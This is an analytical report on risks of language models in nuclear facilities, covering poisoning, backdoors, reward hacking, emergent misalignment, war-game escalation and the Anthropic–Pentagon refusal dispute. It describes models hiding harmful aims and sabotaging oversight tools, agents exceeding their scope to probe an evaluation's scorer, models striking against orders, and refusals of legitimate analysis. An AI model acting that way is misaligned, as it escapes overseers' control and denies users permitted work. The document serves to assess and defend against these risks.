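None of the studies discussed here, including those by Hershkovitz and the Idaho researchers, describes a real poisoning attack on an AI model in a nuclear system. Hershkovitz's four main cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, changes to Wikipedia and an image dataset, a Russian-linked propaganda network, and a study of dosing for the drug warfarin. None of these studies is a register of nuclear incidents, so an attack could have happened, and even been publicly reported, without appearing in them. A government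 that found such an attack might also keep it classified.

There is reason for alarm whether or not tampering has happened before, because poison takes little effort to place and a lot to find. Hershkovitz warns that it could lie dormant until a crisis. Officers at a warning centre would then have the least time to check for it. The attacker might not even have the warning centre in mind. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an online essay, argues that a state could gain substantial leverage by subverting a widely used American model while the United States remained largely unaware. Running that model on an air-gapped computer would not remove its secret loyalty.

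But an outsider would find it very hard to reach one isolated user on purpose. The developer has to collect the poisoned text, the filters have to let it through, and the behaviour has to survive post-training. The warning centre then has to choose that model, and the trigger has to appear in something the model reads there. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of these five things has a one-in-three chance and that they are independent. The chance of all five is

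(1/3)^5 = 1/243,

or about 0.4%. The outsider could repeat the attempt cheaply, but would get no feedback about whether it had worked. If the trigger were too common, some of the model's millions of other users might notice it first.

For a contractor who fine-tunes the centre's own copy, the first four conditions are almost certain to be met. The contractor supplies the data, may be the only one to filter it, does the last round of training and knows who the customer is. Only the trigger remains uncertain, so the chance of success in this example rises to about one in three, roughly 80 times the outsider's. The ratio depends on made-up numbers, but the ranking should hold under most reasonable ones.

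Isolating the model provides only limited protection against a trigger. It prevents an attacker from sending the model a message directly, and the model from sending anything back. But a trigger can be an ordinary feature of the input, such as the year in *Sleeper Agents* or the topic in *Phantom Transfer*, which an attacker doesn't have to send. A rival state also controls part of the warning centre's input, because the sensors monitor that state's own missiles.

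On present evidence, the argument that these attacks are hard to aim is convincing when applied to outsiders, but weak when applied to contractors, insiders, and states that can recruit either. The remaining risk from public data is acceptable for the plutonium study because a separate group repeats the analysis without the model. Someone who does not work for the contractor should still check the contractor's fine-tuning data. The warning centre should accept a fine-tuned model only if cleared and vetted people did the work and two of them approved every change to the data. If the supplier can't arrange that, the centre would be safer with the developer's unmodified model, even if its summaries were somewhat worse.

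## Assessing faults that ordinary training produces

Choosing the developer's unmodified model would protect the warning centre from a dishonest contractor, but the model could still have faults that nobody intended. Developers can train on unrepresentative material, reward the wrong thing, or change more than they meant to in a late round of fine-tuning. Vetting the staff won't find such faults, because everyone involved may have done their job properly. Shaw and colleagues add that AI can fail in unpredictable ways, so users may not foresee a failure or correct it in time. A reviewer can still learn a lot by asking what the developer trained the model on and how it scored the model's answers.

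### The shortage of real crises

Developers can train a model to write computer code on millions of existing programs, and can run its answers to see whether they work. Nuclear crises provide almost nothing comparable. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and few confrontations between nuclear powers have left detailed records. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is one of the best documented. The recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers come to 260,000 words, according to Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. That is roughly 350,000 tokens. As a share of the text on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, it would be

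350,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000002%.

The few records are also biased, because all of these crises ended without nuclear use. They cannot show which decisions would have led to nuclear war.

Developers therefore depend on simulations and on writing about crises. Writers on nuclear strategy devote many pages to how a state might use nuclear weapons, while thousands of uneventful nights at a warning centre leave almost no public text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the way people write about AI in pretraining data affects how well the resulting models behave. The study did not test writing about nuclear war, but the imbalance in that writing could plausibly affect models' behaviour too.

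With simulations, the designer has to decide how often an attack occurs. The odds that an alarming sensor pattern means an attack are

odds after the pattern = odds before it × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the pattern is in attacks than in harmless events. Suppose the ratio is 1,000. If half the training exercises contain an attack, the odds after the pattern are 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If only one real event in 10 million is an attack, the odds are about 1 to 10,000, a probability of 0.01%. A model that had absorbed the odds in the exercises would describe a pattern as a near-certain attack when it was almost certainly harmless.

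The centre's own logs would have the opposite problem. They contain no attacks, so a model trained only on them might learn that every alarming pattern has an innocent explanation. Nobody knows the true rate of attacks, but the reviewer can at least ask what rate the exercises assumed and whether the model's summaries change when the developer varies it. The model in the plutonium study is easier to assess because the laboratory can check its suggestions against real measurements.

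### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used war games to see how language models reason about nuclear conflict. A 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues found that five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Those models are long out of date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models. In its simulations, models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

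In Payne's more detailed tournament, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words so that the models had no numbers to rank them by.

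In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself as two. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
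| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached that level twice, when a rule that simulates accidents raised a lesser nuclear action it had picked to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

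Fourteen appearances are too few to rank the models. Even if the appearances were independent, the 95% confidence interval for tactical use would run from about 60% to 96% for Claude and from about 39% to 84% for GPT-5.2, so the true rates could be the same.

The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines is harder to dismiss. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline and in every appearance in games with one. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training on human ratings made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. He could not check this without OpenAI's training records. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, including fear of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival, so time pressure may not fully explain the change.

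He is equally cautious about why the models used tactical weapons so freely. One possible cause is their training data, which include Cold War writing that treated such weapons as usable. The models may also lack the fear that restrains human leaders, or may have calculated that nuclear use would give them an advantage. The experiment can't separate these causes.

There are serious objections to drawing any conclusion about deployed models from such games. In this one, the side that takes the more escalatory action generally gains territory, and gaining enough territory wins the game, so a model trying to win had good reason to escalate. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, so a model playing that leader was partly doing as instructed. Nobody proposes to let a language model choose nuclear actions, and a model may behave differently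 when it recognises a test.

Payne accepts that the scenarios are artificial, but replies that the models played both sides and behaved quite differently from one another in the same setting, so the setting alone cannot explain what they did. He also notes that strategists such as Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling learned from stylised examples, since they had no nuclear wars to study either. Militaries already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, where its reasoning could influence a crisis even if the AI does not make the final choice.

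The reply is convincing that differences between models in the same game are evidence that training matters. But the frequency of nuclear use depends so heavily on the game's rules that it would be wrong to put the 95% figure into a risk calculation for a real system. The deadline result is more useful for the warning centre, because a model that writes measured summaries on a quiet afternoon might not do so when incoming messages say that officers have three minutes left, and nobody should assume that it will without testing it.

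### Rewards that miss the task

In its simplest form, each update in the reward-based part of post-training changes the weights w to

w + η R(y) ∇ log p_w(y),

where y is an answer the model gave, R(y) is its score, and η is again the size of the step. The developer's intention enters this formula only through the score, so if a bad answer scores well, training makes it more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking when the model learns to satisfy the scoring rule without doing the task.

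It can happen without anyone being careless. Suppose that raters score the warning centre's practice summaries from 0 to 1. A summary that explains a disagreement between two sensors is longer and harder to follow, so it gets 0.8. A summary that leaves the disagreement out reads better and gets 1, unless the rater opens the original reports and notices, in which case it gets 0. If raters open the originals for a fraction c of the summaries, leaving the disagreement out earns an average of 1 − c. Training will favour the omission whenever

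1 − c > 0.8,

which means whenever raters check fewer than 20% of the summaries. All of them could be following their instructions conscientiously. The reviewer should therefore ask how often raters saw the source material, and not just how often they agreed.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to make coding tests report success without solving the problem. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these cheats. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to coding scores, although nobody had rewarded it for that.

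When the researchers asked the model about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding harmful aims. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with software tools. Telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The model seems to have generalised more from what the cheating implied about its role than from the cheating itself.

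The researchers had deliberately supplied the cheats and chosen tasks that allowed them, so these rates do not describe Anthropic's released models. Other results are milder. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on the study's main test of broad misalignment. In open models, cheating has only sometimes led to wider misbehaviour. The studies suggest that reward hacking can damage a model's honesty well beyond the original task, but that the extent varies widely with the model and the training.

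In the plutonium study, the most likely harm is an analysis program that reproduces the laboratory's known results but fails on new measurements. Training that rewards code for passing tests may produce a model whose code passes those tests but is wrong elsewhere. The separate group that writes its own code should catch this, but a physicist who only reruns the model's tests would not. The reviewer should ask the developer which cheats it found during training, how it removed them, and whether it then retrained the model or only corrected the scoring for later versions.

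### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can also change how it behaves on other subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect with other kinds of material. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked the copies 44 questions designed to bring out harmful behaviour. The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, while all those trained on wrong answers became significantly misaligned. Asked for quick ways to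 make money, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot by reading the data. Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers also produced the effect.

Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, some of them reckless or malicious, and that training on bad answers strengthens those characters. A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose the odds of the model answering as a reckless character are 1 to 1,000, and such a character is ten times as likely as a careful one to give each bad answer in the training set. If training on each bad answer multiplied the odds by ten, they would be even after three answers and 100 to 1 after five. Real training shifts the odds in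 the same direction, but much more slowly. The model could fit the examples equally well by learning to give bad answers only about cars, but it had already learned the general character in pretraining, so training could strengthen it.

The OpenAI team had good evidence for this account. They found an internal pattern that was most active in text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned copies made them behave better. They also saw the pattern grow stronger when only 5% of the training answers were bad, before the team could detect misalignment using their 44 questions. A developer could use the pattern as an early warning, but a customer would need the weights to do the same.

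Later studies report different rates for the effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, over 1,344 answers each. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised the rate in a Llama model with 70 billion weights from zero to 40.7%. The model's score on a test of honesty also fell, from 56.3% to 46.2%. At a warning centre, that drop would matter more than a tendency to give criminal advice.

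*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), by contrast, found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. It suggests that smaller models do not reliably show the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples at first seemed to correct affected models almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a superficial property of the data, the models again switched between good and bad behaviour as the training changed. The researchers suspect that some of the effect comes from quirks of the datasets and tests.

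Much of this disagreement probably comes from measurement. Most studies use the original experiment's method, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the results of this method depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. The paper compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways. The Llama result also makes a firm threshold of 200 billion weights hard to accept. Enough teams have produced the effect to show that it is real, but the rate in one model is a poor guide to the rate in another. The warning centre would need to compare its own model before and after fine-tuning, on summaries as well as on general questions.

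The share of bad data matters too. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it took 75%. A few mistakes in a laboratory's documents are therefore unlikely to cause this fault. A fine-tuning set built largely from superseded procedures or faulty old code would be more worrying, especially if secrecy meant few people could check it. Wang and colleagues warn that these figures are not a lower limit, since deliberate poisoning can work with much less bad data.

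Developers can reduce the risk with fairly simple changes to training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. For models that customers can fine-tune only through the developer's service, using smaller training steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment. A reviewer can therefore ask a contractor for test results from several points during fine-tuning, not only from the finished model.

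Repair after the fact is quick but less reliable. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on correct answers, its malicious replies almost disappeared within 35 small training steps. Correct health advice worked nearly as well as correct code, but the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with correct code. A laboratory could likewise remove the conspicuous behaviour and leave the technical fault that caused it.

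Some repairs also reduce the bad behaviour without eliminating it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three of the methods developers use made misalignment less frequent, but it still appeared in particular contexts, including some harmless ones. The result resembles a backdoor, although nobody planted it. Careful pretraining did not prevent misalignment either. In *Alignment Pretraining*, all four models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including those that had behaved best beforehand. Good records for the base model are therefore not evidence about a fine-tuned version.

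Leaving out part of a model's training can also have unintended effects. OpenAI keeps an internal version of GPT-4o that it never trained to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject, and that fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made this worse. The weapons laboratories use a model with specially configured guardrails. If the developer produced that version by changing the model's training, and not just the filters around it, the reviewer should ask for a full set of tests on the version the laboratories received.

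### Agents that exceeded their authorised scope

Two events in 2026 show related problems outside staged experiments. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

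METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.

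One would expect that motive from models whose training had rewarded high scores, and it makes the laboratory studies of reward hacking look less artificial. It does not prove the cause, because METR described only what the agents appeared to be trying to do in one evaluation. Tracing the behaviour to a particular stage of training would take further experiments. OpenAI evidently thought its training needed attention, because in August it announced that it had paused reward-based training for two weeks on models intended for release.

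In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is reassuring that the tests found the problem before release. But the report doesn't specify how often the model exceeded its scope or on what tasks, so a buyer could not use it to estimate the risk from OpenAI's other models.

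Neither event involved a nuclear system. The agents at Hugging Face were in a very different position from the model on Venado, which runs on a classified network, and from the document assistant at Diablo Canyon, which cannot operate equipment. An air-gapped computer is a stronger barrier than a test environment that relies on software to keep agents in. The intrusion still matters to anyone who downloads open-weight models, because it reached a company that distributes them. A buyer should compare the hash of a downloaded file with one that the developer published elsewhere.

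A reviewer who grades a proposed use by what the model is permitted to do could underestimate an agent that finds a way to do more. It would be safer to grade an agent by everything its accounts, tools and network connections make technically possible. In the plutonium study, the model currently only writes code for physicists to run, but the study could become riskier than its intermediate grade suggests if the laboratory let the model run its own code on a supercomputer. A rule against changing the official data would then offer little protection unless the model's account also lacked write access to them.

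## Restrictions the supplier trains into the model

A developer can deliberately train a model to refuse some lawful requests from its users. Most commercial developers do this openly. Anthropic publishes a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes one it calls the Model Spec. Each describes how the company wants its models to behave. In 2026 the limits Anthropic placed on its model, Claude, led to a dispute with the Pentagon and to rulings in which two federal courts gave "supply-chain risk" different meanings.

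### How written principles become behaviour

During post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on example conversations in which the answers follow the principles. Raters or a second model then score the first model's new answers on how well they follow those principles. When someone asks for help making a nerve agent, a refusal scores much higher than a recipe.

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In an idealised version of this training, the effect on a given request is

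odds of refusing afterwards = odds before × exp(ΔR/β),

where ΔR is the number of points by which a refusal outscores an answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the model refused a request 10% of the time before training, that a refusal scores one point more than an answer, and that β is 0.2. The odds of refusing rise from 1 to 9 to about 16 to 1, so the model now refuses 94% of the time. It still answers the other 6%, because training has given it a strong tendency and not a rule.

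The tendency also extends to requests that resemble the forbidden ones. An analyst asking for a summary of an intercepted message about a bombing uses many of the same words as someone planning a bombing. Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence, according to the conservative outlet PJ Media's account of the appeal record, *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). In 2025 it also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or negligent.

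Developers also restrict models with filters and with contracts, and the three methods leave the customer with different amounts of control.

| | Trained-in refusal | Separate filter | Contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the weights | In software around the model | In a signed agreement |
| What happens when a user asks for a restricted task | The model usually declines | The software blocks or records the request | Nothing, unless someone notices and objects |
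| Who can remove it | Whoever can retrain the model | Whoever runs the software | The parties, by agreement |
| On an air-gapped computer | Works as before | Works only if someone installs it there | The supplier cannot see whether the customer complies |

Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, had a filter that recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy that applied to the Pentagon was purely contractual. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the military did with the model.

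A government might welcome trained-in refusals because they still work if a thief copies the weights or a cleared employee misuses the computer, and because the developer has seen the model fail in more ways than any customer has. But an officer cannot switch the refusals off in an emergency, and nobody can list in advance every request that will trigger one.

### The two limits and "all lawful uses"

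US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov in March 2025. After an 18-month review, the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and also weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

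In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He added that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Testing could in principle settle the argument about weapons, but the one about surveillance is political, and the Pentagon could fairly reply that Congress should decide it. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

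Two incidents added to the mistrust. Michael later told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. After that meeting, an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The administrative record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or the model's reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

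On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the model as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth signed designations under two statutes. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

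### Michael's case against the model

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a later court filing, the government added that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

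Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. The model's weights do not change on their own. Any new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version and decide when to install it. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported that by May, Anthropic's lawyers were arguing that Hegseth had abandoned his claim about interference during operations and now feared limits that the company might build into a model before delivery and that tests might not catch.

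That remaining fear is technically sound. The experiments on backdoors and secret loyalties show that tests can miss a deliberate alteration, and a rogue developer could make one without the company's knowledge. But this applies to any supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. In the government's view, Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that the Pentagon could no longer trust it.

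A company with strong views about how people use its product has a motive for sabotage that an indifferent supplier lacks. Still, a company planning secret sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. The Pentagon said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for intrusions, but did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

### Two statutes and two meanings

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
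|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Hostile motive | Required, in both courts' view | Not required, in the appeals court majority's view |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Court set the designation aside, 27 August 2026 | Court upheld the designation, 25 September 2026 |

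Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010, when it worried that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The section covers national security systems, which include equipment integral to a weapon and systems for commanding military forces, so it would apply to nuclear command. Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that its definition concerns covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms, however stubbornly. The Pentagon remained free to buy from another supplier. Lin also found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its public statements, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and not properly considered milder measures.

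The case under section 4713 went directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

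Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that when Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, it manipulates the model's design and operation in the ordinary sense of the word. Because Anthropic admits doing this, Katsas called the manipulation a "certainty" and not just a risk, RedState reported. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but held that a supplier's motives do not matter under the statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also let Hegseth stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses system by system.

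The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, but the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the majority found an ordinary dispute over a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

Lin and the majority also focused on different restrictions. Lin described the two disputed limits as promises in a contract. The majority relied on restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Both descriptions can be accurate, and together they reveal a weakness in the Pentagon's demand. If Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" term, the weights would not have changed, so the model would have refused just as often.

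Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation, because the phrase ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate as a supply-chain risk any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike. The National Law Review gives the example of a company that can cut off its software when a customer does not pay. That company could be a supply-chain risk because it can deny the government access.

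Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

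Neither definition helps much in deciding on nuclear-related access. The majority's reading covers ordinary post-training, since every developer that trains its model to refuse anything has arranged how the model will operate. A designation under that reading could therefore rest on either a refusal that the supplier announced or a backdoor that it hid, and only the backdoor would deceive the warning centre. Section 3252 separates the two but leaves out accidental faults, which are probably more common than either. A reviewer should treat a designation as a legal bar on buying the product and look elsewhere for evidence about the model.

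### The effect on nuclear agencies

The dispute affected two nuclear agencies outside the Pentagon within days. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise a Claude model and told staff that its use was "strictly prohibited". The following week, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work it funded if that work used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders.

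*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that NNSA had been working with Anthropic since August 2025 on a tool to detect when people use AI to learn about nuclear weapons for harmful purposes. Such a tool is a separate filter of the kind described above, so the dispute put a safeguard against nuclear misuse at risk. The Department of Energy told Salem that it was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic, as the President had directed. The models Los Alamos had announced for Venado were OpenAI's, so the order did not apply to them.

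The agencies acted on the President's order, and the court's account of their decisions mentions no assessment of Claude's training or behaviour. Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March restored the situation that existed before 27 February, leaving NNSA free to resume the work or end it by ordinary lawful means. The September ruling concerns only the Pentagon and its contractors. A company that works for both NNSA and the Pentagon may still stop using Claude altogether, because it can be hard to show that staff who share an office and a computer system never used Claude on a Pentagon contract.

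The published facts include little about nuclear uses. The California court's account mentions nuclear agencies only among those that stopped using Claude. The main exception is a Washington Post report that negotiators had argued about a hypothetical nuclear attack and whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. This concerned missile defence, not launching nuclear weapons. An interceptor targets a warhead rather than people, so it isn't clear that a limit on lethal autonomous warfare would have applied.

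### Whether a model for nuclear work should be able to refuse

The Pentagon's argument about authority is strong, because elected leaders, unlike a software company, answer to voters for nuclear forces. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a think tank that supports the designation, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. An intercontinental missile, for example, takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive, and no officer should have to spend any of that time calling a supplier.

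Trained-in refusals would also tend to come at the worst moment. Suppose that the model at the warning centre refuses to summarise 1% of reports that describe an attack, and that a crisis brings 100 such reports. If the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The centre might receive no such reports on an ordinary day, so months of trouble-free service would not reveal the problem. An open refusal is at least easy to notice, unlike a vague summary from a model that only partly complied.

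The Pentagon has a weaker case for a model that never refuses. Its spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company's agreement with the Pentagon contained similar prohibitions. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #158* that the agreement let OpenAI choose its own safeguards and refuse requests. If that account is right, the Pentagon has already accepted a supplier whose model can refuse, and its real objection was to Anthropic making the final decision.

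A model that obeys every instruction will also obey an intruder or a disloyal employee. Removing refusals can also have side effects, as Wang and colleagues found with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI never trained to refuse harmful requests.

Anthropic's engineering argument is persuasive. A supplier that thinks its product is unfit for a task should say so, and may decline to sell it for that task. But the supplier is not qualified to judge individual military decisions, because its staff cannot see the classified facts. Neither is the model, which on a closed network usually cannot check whether an order is lawful or whether the person giving it has the authority they claim. A soldier who doubts that an order is lawful, by contrast, can question it, consult a lawyer and answer to a court for refusing.

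Refusal is also a poor barrier against catastrophic actions. A model that refused 9,999 out of 10,000 forbidden instructions would fail at 100 times the one-in-a-million limit that weapon designers apply to accidents. If a model must never send a launch order or move a control rod, the agency should not give it any connection that would let it do so.

A model for nuclear work may refuse requests, provided that it does so openly and the agency buying it knew beforehand which kinds it would refuse. The government should decide which lawful tasks the model is for, and the supplier should decide whether to sell it for those tasks. The supplier should also give the agency the written principles it trained the model on, and tell the agency if they change in a later version. If the two disagree about whether the model is reliable enough, neither should decide alone, because the supplier has a product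 and a reputation to protect and the agency may already have promised its commanders a working system.

For the plutonium study, this would require little change. A mistaken refusal might delay a physicist by an afternoon, and the laboratory could reasonably keep the model's refusals on unrelated dangers, such as biological weapons. The warning centre would need a version that the supplier had trained to read and summarise reports of violence without refusing. It would have to repeat its tests on that version, since the retraining could have changed other behaviour. If the supplier would not provide one, the centre should buy a different model, which it can do under ordinary procurement rules without declaring anyone a security risk.

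## Testing the finished model and reading the results

If a supplier gives the warning centre a version of the model retrained to read reports of violence, the centre has to decide which tests to repeat and how much it can conclude from the results. Arms inspectors have sometimes had an easier task. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had the same first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by their neutron radiation, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. A language model gives off no comparable signal, so testers have to rely on samples of its behaviour and patterns in its weights.

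### Three questions for testers

Testers may want to know whether the model does its job, whether it gives out dangerous nuclear knowledge, and whether it behaves as authorised. A good result on one of these is little evidence about the others.

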